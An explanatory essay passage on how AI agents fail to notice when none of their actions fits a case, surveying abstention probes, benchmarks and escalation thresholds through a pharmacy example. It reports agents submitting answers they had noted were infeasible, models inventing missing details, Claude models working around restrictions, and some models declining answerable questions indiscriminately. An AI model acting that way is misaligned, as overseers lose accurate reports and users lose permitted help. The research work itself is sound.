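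The detectors are still useful. Even in the hardest test, the largest network's confidence flagged 44% of the outside images. But given these results, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the categories fit.

### The trouble with "something else"

Statisticians argued about this difficulty long before neural networks. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the British statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis. Leonard Savage, an American founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis, a term associated with Abner Shimony.

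Savage illustrated the danger with californium, a radioactive metal. A list of temperatures seems to cover every possible answer to the question of its melting point. But californium might turn directly into gas, or soften gradually like glass, and then it would have no melting point. A scientist who applied Bayes' rule to the thermometer readings would still get a probability for each temperature, but the calculation would assume that a melting point exists and leave out the chance that it doesn't. The classifier's 94% similarly assumes that one of its categories fits the case.

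Barnard wasn't satisfied with "something else", because a hypothesis must give the data a probability before the data can count for or against it. He asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. No one can say, because the phrase covers a two-headed penny, a penny with two tails and countless other possibilities.

The example with options A and B shows how much depends on this missing number. Suppose "something else" starts with a probability of 1%, and A and B share the rest equally. If "something else" would produce the message once in a million times, its probability rises to 95% and the case should clearly go to a person. If it would produce the message once in a billion times, its probability is only 2%, and A still has nearly 98%. Nothing about A or B helps to decide whether one in a million or one in a billion is right.

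The starting probability is just as uncertain. Savage thought it was usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the discussion, called it ε, the letter mathematicians often use for a tiny quantity. Barnard answered that it could be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Lindley argued in defence that all probabilities are conditional on something, which is true but helps only if people remember the condition. E. S. Pearson, also present, suggested that "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Software that compares the 94% with an escalation threshold also leaves out the condition.

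### Small worlds

Savage's theory represents a decision-maker's beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world. He largely avoided the problem by limiting the theory to what he called small worlds. For a learner, according to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), the structure of a small world is fully known, while some relevant aspect of a large world may be unknown or unanticipated. Savage compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", in a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

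*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world. Binmore explains that before the formal theory can begin, the decision-maker has to imagine every piece of information that might arrive, ask what they would believe in each case, and revise their first impressions until all these beliefs are consistent. Savage did something like this himself when he changed his answers to a puzzle after the economist Maurice Allais showed him they were inconsistent. In a large world, no one can go through every possibility in advance, so when something unforeseen happens, it may be reasonable to rethink the problem instead of just updating the old probabilities.

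Binmore also stresses that the theory requires probabilities to be consistent with each other, not accurate. The pharmacy assistant's probabilities could be fully consistent and still describe a small world in which customers only ever want one of three things. That small world is good enough for the white pill, but the morphine message falls outside it, and the assistant has no step for rethinking the problem.

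### Expecting the list to be incomplete

A person can suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call having an incomplete list limited awareness. They define someone as aware of a possibility if that person could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may consider only whether the rent will rise, and then realise that the landlord might sell. The tenant already knew that landlords sell flats but had not considered it in this decision.

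Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a catch-all covering every other way the world might be, because it would have to include possibilities they cannot conceive of. They accept a more modest version, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out. The tenant, for example, could reserve some probability for "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement". People also learn from experience where such gaps are likely. They have learned to expect new technologies to have side effects that no one can yet name.

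*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how choices can reveal the size of this reserve. It considers two drugs for the same illness, each of which may succeed, fail or produce "none of the above". The old drug has a long record without surprises, while the new one did better in trials but may have unknown long-term effects. A patient might rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, but still take the old one. These choices would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only possible outcomes.

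Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and an unforeseen effect −200. The old drug has a 60% chance of success, so it is worth 60. The new one has a 70% chance of success and a 10% chance of an unforeseen effect, so it is worth 70 − 20, or 50. The patient can therefore act sensibly on a fear of something they cannot describe. Karni and Vierø prove that, if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, one can infer from those preferences the probability and value the person assigns to the unknown.

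This partly answers Barnard, since "something else" can have a meaningful starting probability. But that probability is the judgement of the person choosing, and the theory does not show whether 10% is accurate. Past surprises do not show this either. In Karni and Vierø's account, a discovery can make further surprises seem less likely, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or more likely, as when the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

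A starting probability does not supply the missing likelihood either. It can justify caution about a whole class of cases. For example, a pharmacy owner who expects surprises in messages that mention a death could send them all to a pharmacist. But the probability does not help an assistant recognise that a particular message, such as the one about the finished box of sleeping tablets, belongs to "something else".

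### Do language models escape the problem?

One could object that all this applies to classifiers, and a modern language model is not one. It chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but strings of tokens can describe practically anything. Given the morphine message, a current model would very probably recognise a bereavement, offer condolences and explain how to return the drug. It could describe the case instead of just labelling it "something else".

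Much of this is right. The breadth of a language model's training also matters, and Li and colleagues concede that training on varied data reduces the problem for image models. There is also evidence that language models have separate signals for whether a question can be answered and whether their answer is correct.

But a model that can describe a case may still be unable to act on it. Suppose the pharmacy replaces its classifier with a language model and gives it the same three actions as tools. The model can write a sympathetic reply, but it cannot collect the morphine or call a pharmacist. If its instructions require it to resolve each message with a tool, it still has to choose between "refill", "cancel" and "explain". If the software also requires a confidence score for that choice, the score again covers only the listed actions. BART also had broad language training, yet its confidence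 was a poor guide once its output was limited to three labels, though it is far smaller and older than the models behind today's agents.

A fluent model may also recast a strange case as a familiar one. An agent that handles a message in several steps might first summarise it as "customer reports patient deceased, wishes to close prescription". Every word of that summary is defensible except "wishes". The next step works from the summary, which makes cancelling the best action, and the record then shows a valid cancellation with a sensible reason. This fits Gourabathina and colleagues' idea of a model that answers a different question from the user's. This example illustrates how an agent could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often current agents do.

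A model that would describe the bereavement if asked, but does not consider it when choosing a tool, is unaware of it in that decision by Steele and Stefánsson's definition. The pharmacy could easily add the missing reflection by having the model write down, before each action, what is happening and whether any of its tools suits the situation. It could also give the model a fourth tool that passes the message to a pharmacist.

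In that arrangement, the model can recognise the morphine message without a likelihood for "something else", because it has a better description of the message than any the tools provide. Similarly, a chemist who knows about glass can notice that a substance is softening instead of melting. The language model therefore helps most when a case fits none of its tools' categories but does fit something it learned in training. When it has no good description either, it is in much the same position as the classifier, but its wrong answer can be more convincing.

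## What signals show that the categories have failed?

If 94% confidence in "cancel" gives no warning about the morphine message, the warning has to come from somewhere else. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for it inside the model. The study distinguishes giving a wrong answer to a question that has a right one from answering a question that nobody should have tried to answer. A system that abstains whenever confidence is low treats both failures as the same problem.

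### Two failures and two signals

Wagner put about 300 questions to each of five language models that are small by current standards, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from SelfAware, a test set that mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. Each question fell into one of three groups: the model answered it correctly, answered it wrongly, or should not have answered it. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

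Wagner compared two sources of information about each question. Output confidence combined the average probability of the tokens in the answer with a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. The hidden state was the set of numbers inside the network once it had read the question and before it wrote anything. For each source, Wagner trained one small classifier to predict whether the answer would be right and another to predict whether the question was answerable. Researchers call such a classifier a probe when it reads a model's internal numbers. The AUROC ranges across the five models were:

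| Source | Right or wrong answer? | Answerable question? |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The pattern is clearest in the averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. On a standardised scale, its confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so it was slightly higher for questions with no answer than for those the model got wrong. The answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, hardly differing between right and wrong answers but falling far lower for unanswerable questions.

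The training labels could have produced this result, because they put right and wrong answers together under "answerable". Wagner therefore trained another version without the wrongly answered questions. That version still grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones.

The white pill should score low on confidence and high on answerability, and the morphine message should score the reverse. That difference would give the pharmacy the signal it needs, if the scores worked as well on real messages as on SelfAware.

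### How much of the signal is in the wording?

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in subject and vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only the words of each question, without a language model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the near-perfect result could therefore come from recognising what a philosophical question looks like.

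Some of the signal survives a change of wording. Wagner tested the Gemma probe on a mix of questions about invented countries and similar questions about real ones, and it scored 0.76. The model's ordinary confidence scored 0.90 on the same questions because it dropped on unfamiliar names. Confidence doesn't work as a warning when the model answers fluently, as the pharmacy's classifier did.

A harder test used CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Some of the questions rest on a false premise and others don't, but all come from the same period, and the words alone gave an AUROC of only 0.59. Output confidence was close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58. The trained probes reached 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method based on the difference between the two groups' average hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models whether a question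 rested on a false premise gave 0.64 to 0.67 on four of them and 0.43, worse than chance, on the fifth.

Relying on a signal of this strength leads to many unnecessary escalations. Wagner set thresholds meant to keep the models from answering more than 15% of the false-premise questions. On fresh questions, the models stayed within that limit but answered only 9% to 27% of the sound ones. A pharmacy that screened messages this way would send at least 73% of its routine ones to a pharmacist.

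The morphine message is further from the training examples than anything in CREPE, because it isn't a question and contains nothing false. A probe trained on unanswerable questions might react to it, but nobody has tested that. A better candidate would be a probe trained on past messages that pharmacists had marked as fitting none of the three actions. Both probes need access to the model's internals, so the pharmacy would have to run the model itself or persuade the supplier to build the probe.

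### Telling a model to check premises

Telling a model to point out false assumptions takes less work than using a probe, but in Wagner's test it made the model more willing to object without making it any better at judging when to. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt also asked it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. For example, it told one user that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

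Wagner then added the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious. The model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same share of questions was chosen at random. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but by the usual definition precision rose from 56% to 75%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. It challenged 76% of flawed questions and 78% of sound ones when every question had the instruction, but 41% and 16% when the probe selected the questions.

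Noticing a false premise is also easier than explaining it. When every question came with the instruction, Llama corrected the premise in only 47% of the flawed questions, according to an automatic comparison with human corrections. The comparison misses some good paraphrases, so the true figure may be higher. Failing to explain the problem matters less for escalation, since a pharmacist who receives the morphine message needs to know that something is wrong with "cancel" and can work out the rest.

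### Two error budgets

Wagner also combined the two signals into one rule, under which the model answers only if its answerability score and its confidence both clear their thresholds. The rule sets a separate limit for each kind of failure. In the main test, the model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions it would get wrong.

One set of questions was used to choose the thresholds and a second to check them. The second set was small, so the check used a cautious upper estimate of each error rate. In that set, the rule let through none of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the 41 unanswerable questions, for an upper estimate of 7%, and 3 of its 18 wrong answers, for an upper estimate of 38%. Both estimates were within their budgets. On a third set, the rule let through 12 of the model's 16 correct answers, while a threshold on confidence alone that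 met the same budgets let through only 5.

These are small numbers, and only two of the five models passed both checks under this rule. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B passed 68 times and Gemma 2 2B only 18. The limit on wrong answers is also lenient, and no model could meet a stricter limit of 30%.

A formula that merged the two signals into one score did slightly better on Llama, letting through 13 of the 16 correct answers. But a merged score hides the reason for a rejection. With separate scores, the pharmacy could ask the customer about the white pill and send a message with low answerability straight to a pharmacist.

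### Reading doubts while the model reasons

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can include a warning that is missing from the answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning of two such models often contained doubts about unanswerable questions, but the final answer was still definite.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap in mathematics. The researchers gave five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters problems that had been deliberately made unanswerable, for example by including an undefined operation "⊗". The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. Some invented the missing details and solved the problem anyway. Others kept repeating their reasoning until they ran out of tokens, even after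 writing that information was missing. When the researchers interrupted these stuck models and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly replied "I don't know" at some point on more than half of the problems.

They then trained probes to read the hidden states throughout the reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. When the probe's estimate crossed a threshold, the system inserted a warning that the problem might lack information, told the model not to guess, and let it stop early. This raised the abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about one or two percentage points for most models.

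The warning mattered as much as the signal. Without the warning, letting the models stop early made them invent answers more often, because a model that has to finish at once tends to make up whatever is missing. A pharmacy assistant that has only "refill", "cancel" and "explain" would have the same problem, however good its probe.

A system can get part of this benefit without access to the model's internals. In one variant, the system asked the model for a provisional answer at intervals and stepped in as soon as the model replied "I don't know". For one model, this raised abstention from 21% to 42%, compared with 74% for the probe. For another, it reached 67%, compared with 75% for the probe.

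Most of these problems would be solvable with one more fact, so they resemble the missing new address more than the morphine message. Some of the spoiled problems are closer to the morphine message because their creators deleted the question and left only a description, much as the bereaved customer describes a situation without asking for anything. The main results combine these problems with the other kinds, so they don't show whether the probe detects a missing question.

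### Recovering the question the model answered

Gourabathina and colleagues turned their idea that a failing model has answered a different question into a test called Trace Inversion:

1. The model reasons its way to an answer.
2. A language model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to address.
3. Three methods compare the reconstruction with the original, and the system abstains if most of them find a mismatch.

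One comparison uses numerical representations of the original question and its reconstruction to measure how close they are in meaning. In another, a language model judges whether the two share the same intent, framing and context. In the last, a separate model checks whether the original supports the reconstruction.

In one example, a user describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a ride and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The reconstructed question asks who is *more likely* to be uncomfortable. This small change replaces a question about two particular people, which the text can't answer, with one the model can answer from stereotypes. The numerical comparison missed the change, but the check for support caught it. The numerical comparison was the best of the three on mathematics, probably because an invented quantity changes the question more visibly.

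Trace Inversion beat all five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of nine datasets and four models. With the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the runner-up. The correct choice was to abstain whenever the answer would be wrong, so the score covers ordinary mistakes as well as flawed questions. Trace Inversion scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on similar datasets without them, while the other methods scored 14 to 20 points lower on average.

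This method seems the most likely of those so far to catch the morphine message. Reasoning that ends in "cancel" would probably treat the message as a request, so the reconstruction might be "Please cancel my late mother's morphine prescription." The numerical comparison could miss the difference because the subject is the same, but a language model asked about intent should detect that the customer never asked for a cancellation. The method would fail if the reasoning quoted the message word for word, because the reconstruction would then match it.

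It would also flag the white pill if the assistant silently settled on the blood pressure tablet, so a mismatch doesn't show which kind of problem has occurred. It would probably miss the finished box of sleeping tablets, because "Can I have an early refill?" is close to what the customer wrote and the danger is in what the message implies. The method requires access to the model's reasoning but not its internals, so it suits a pharmacy that rents a model, provided the supplier shows the reasoning in full.

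### Is the fault in the question or in the model?

A model could also report why it is stuck. Ren and colleagues tested this with UA-Bench, which has more than 3,500 questions. Some were answerable but very hard, such as olympiad mathematics and questions that normally require a web search. The others were ambiguous, subjective or incomplete. Each of 18 models could answer, declare the question uncertain, or declare it sound but beyond the model's ability.

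The models were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On questions of knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 out of 100 for the first and 4.0 for the second, on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o was more balanced, with 78.2 and 66.6. Reasoning often made the problem worse. On mathematics, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored zero, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suspect that training models to reason biases them towards treating problems as solvable, so that when they fail they attribute the failure to the question.

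Models can mistake a flaw in the question for a limit of their own, or the reverse. One problem was to find Marissa and Ruiz's total chocolate output, given only Marissa's rate relative to Ruiz's. Models often introduced symbols for the missing rates, then cited their own inability to find the values. Another question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a certain leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague.

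If the morphine message reached a pharmacist marked "ambiguous question", the pharmacist might write back to ask what the customer meant. If it were marked "too difficult", the pharmacist might look for a hard pharmacological problem. The approach needs no access to the model's internals, and another label, "none of my actions suits this", would be easy to add. Wagner's results suggest testing such a label on routine messages as well, since a model that looks for messages its actions don't suit may wrongly flag routine ones.

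### What newer models notice

The tests described so far mostly used small models or models from 2024 and 2025. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.), the broadest earlier study, tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on questions whose answer nobody knows to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters was barely more reliable at abstaining than one with 8 billion. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

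Recent models do much better when the flaw is plain and the test allows them to report it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes 30 mechanics problems, each with one detail altered to make it impossible. Three recent models each rejected 23 to 28 of them. In *EarthRecord* (2026), where agents answer questions about decades of satellite images, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs on questions without enough evidence.

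Some of that caution is indiscriminate. In the satellite test, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra also declined 30% to 43% of the time on questions about recognising what the images showed, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time. Rewording the engineering prompt to ask about flaws led three of four models to reject more impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer sound ones. Wagner found the same trade-off in much smaller models.

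In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a model notices that none of the answers it is offered is right. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic and gave each to eight recent models in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. Both let the model abstain. A model that noticed the missing answer should abstain far more often in the second version, but the average abstention rate rose by only five percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 63% to 74% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 36% to 47%. The rises for the other six models were too small to rule out chance.

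Ignorance explains only part of this. A model that can't identify the right answer can't tell that it is missing, but GPT-5.6 Terra picked the right answer about half the time when it was available, twice the rate of guessing, and still abstained only 1.5% of the time when it was gone. Language models generated and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. The wrong options were also the right kind of answer, so this tests how models handle an incomplete list, not a category breakdown.

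Models also have to detect problems that nobody has told them to look for. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. One is for a book with print larger than 12 points, although the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected between 58% and 60% of the flaws. When they detected a flaw, they usually identified it correctly and responded sensibly, so the weak point is detection. Smaller models already in use can be far worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices on 110 questions based on false premises, and the model confidently answered 69% of them.

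*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) offers a partial explanation: models notice a gap more readily than an unsupported detail that fills it. One test problem gave the number of items Jones had but no price. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model objected that it had no financial information. When the question instead added a price of $3, which appeared nowhere in the problem, the model multiplied and answered $42. Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, objections were 8 to 30 percentage points less common when the added detail was usable. Madiraju concedes that accepting a user's price is often reasonable, so the result shows what prompts models to check, not that they check badly.

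That is a problem for cases like the morphine message, which contains everything "cancel" requires: a patient, a drug and a good reason to end the prescription. A pharmacy that relies on its assistant to notice missing information would get no warning. Madiraju also told a small model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. The model then labelled 5% of the contradictory questions correctly, down from 30%, and got fewer of the sound ones right.

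### How experts notice

*A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (2007), by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, describes how people handle the same problem. A frame is a story, map or plan that explains what someone is seeing. It also determines what they pay attention to and what they expect to happen next. When something violates those expectations, they may question the frame, compare it with others, look for a new one, or keep it and explain the surprise away.

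Klein's best-known example, from his earlier research on firefighters, is a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement. He hadn't suspected a basement fire, and ordered the evacuation only because his explanation of what was happening had stopped working.

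Most of the machine signals above depend on the message or on the model's state as it responds. An expert also checks what else should be true if the frame is right. This check could catch the customer who finished the box of sleeping tablets last night, whom most of the other methods would probably miss. If the request is a routine refill, the last box should have lasted about a month, so a pharmacist who saw that it was supplied three days ago would start to wonder about an overdose. The morphine message violates weaker expectations, since someone who wants to cancel a prescription usually says so and has little reason to mention the fridge.

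An agent could imitate this without any access to its internals. Before each action, it would list what should be true if the action were appropriate and compare the list with the message and the record. How well this would work is unknown, because Klein's theory comes from studies of people and doesn't predict how often a language model would notice a violated expectation. A fluent model may be good at explaining surprises away. The check also depends on knowing what to expect. In Klein's account, experts and novices reason in much the same way, but experts have more frames. A trainee who has never dealt with an overdose might take "I finished the box last night" as a good reason to order another.

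## Do today's agents ask for help at the right moment?

An agent that notices a problem still has to interrupt its work and tell someone. In most of the tests described so far, any flaw was in the question from the start. An agent at work often finds a problem later, when it opens a record or runs a command, and by then it may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

### A test with gaps that surface during the work

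*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), measured how well agents ask for help in that situation. The researchers chose 300 tasks that strong models could already do, half of them software changes and half database queries. Annotators then removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task, creating 1,131 gaps.

About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. One task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south.

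The agent's instructions say that a knowledgeable colleague is available for anything it cannot resolve from its surroundings. A language model plays the colleague and compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap, the agent gets the prepared answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps become apparent only as the agent explores. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

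In this test, recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. The main score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps has 80% recall and 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. The researchers also recorded whether the agent completed the task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied at the start and then with the option of asking for it.

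| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
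| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

All four models did far worse when they had to ask. Claude and Gemini had lower recall on code than on databases, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to the models' general knowledge of engineering. With that knowledge, a model can fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting that anything was missing.

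The completion rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to close every gap to complete a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 managed on the database tasks.

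Question scoring is also strict. A question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one of them, and a question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, whereas a real colleague would probably ask what the agent meant. But strict scoring doesn't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question per database task, even though those tasks had four gaps on average.

### Stuck, and submitting anyway

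Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by how the agent failed. The three model families tended to fail in different ways.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without recognising that they lacked information. In one database task, the documentation stated that the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database. GPT-5.4 used the column anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". Giving these models someone to ask made little difference, because they rarely recognised a need to ask.

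Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions, but imprecisely. It asked 6.6 per database task, compared with 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, and found slightly fewer gaps. When Gemini had no one to ask, its tool-use failures mostly came from never running the decisive query. When it could ask, it usually ran a query, but the query was wrong in 14 of the 17 remaining tool-use failures.

Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In some database tasks, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and found this kind of behaviour in 45% of them. Claude had nobody to ask in those attempts, so submitting something may have been the natural way to finish. But when it could ask, the share was still 40% (8 of 20 failures).

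The paper presents this as a trait of Claude in particular, but the evidence for that is weak. In 12 of 34 comparable failures where it could ask for help, GPT-5.3-Codex submitted work despite clear signs that it was wrong, and Gemini did so in 11 of 35. Unlike them, Claude wrote down that the task was infeasible. Software that monitors an agent's reasoning could pick up such a statement and alert someone even if the agent doesn't.

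Agents also keep going when the obstacle is a prohibition. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its Claude models in October 2026. Anthropic said that in most of them the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Newer models

The models in the table are no longer the best available, and completion rates have risen a lot. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex 4.3%. The percentages are unlabelled, but they are consistent with the share of the 300 tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

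Opus 4.6 scored only 24% on that measure in the original paper, so the procedure has probably changed, and scores can be safely compared only within the ranking. Newer models do not always score higher there. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, compared with 41.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better judgement about when to ask. The researchers made the gaps very hard to guess and discarded tasks that models could complete more than 5% of the time without asking, so the leading models must be getting many answers by asking. But the completion rate doesn't penalise needless questions, so a model that asked about everything could score well. Only precision would show the burden on the person answering. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained models on them, deliberately or not.

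### Early questions and late ones

HiL-Bench gives a good question the same credit no matter when the agent asks it, but in practice an answer can come too late to help. For example, an agent that has spent thirty steps building a table by calendar quarter gains little from learning that its user meant fiscal quarters.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how delays in getting clarification affect agents' success. They gave agents incomplete instructions, then supplied the missing part themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the task normally took. The clearest results come from short tasks that required a range of online tools. When the goal was unclear and never clarified, agents completed 40% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts. Clarifying the goal after 10% of the steps raised this to 78%, close to the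 80% they achieved with full instructions. Clarifying it after 30% raised the figure only to 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped.

Delay did less harm when agents were missing a data source. Agents that learned which source to use after 10% of the steps completed 46% of the tasks, and those that learned halfway through completed 36%. Those that learned 90% of the way through completed only 25%, compared with 33% for agents that never received the information, perhaps because they tried to rework a nearly finished job. These percentages come from small samples of 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each type of missing information.

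The researchers also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the results for unclear goals carry over to office work, questions about the goal came after they had lost most of their value.

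Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which seems harsh because every task lacked something. Agents could complete some of the tasks anyway, but the count of sessions does not show how many of the 52 questions were unnecessary. All three models have since been superseded.

### How sure is sure enough?

A model may keep a decision because it overrates its own accuracy or because it is willing to take a larger risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated these two causes by telling models how reliable their predictions were likely to be.

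They used records of real decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the outcome with a hint, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

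All eight models escalated less often when the hint was more reliable, but they differed greatly in how much reliability they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's choices to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
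| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Model size does not explain the differences in threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's.

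None of these thresholds is wrong, since the models had no information about how bad a mistake was compared with asking. Under the basic cost formula, 53% is right if a mistake is about twice as bad as asking, and 91% is right if it is about eleven times as bad. The danger is that an organisation adopts one of these risk thresholds without knowing it. If the pharmacy's assistant ran on GPT-5-mini, it would fill the order for the white pill on its 55% guess slightly more often than not. If the owner switched to GPT-5-nano to save money, the assistant would usually ask, and the pharmacists would have far more questions to answer.

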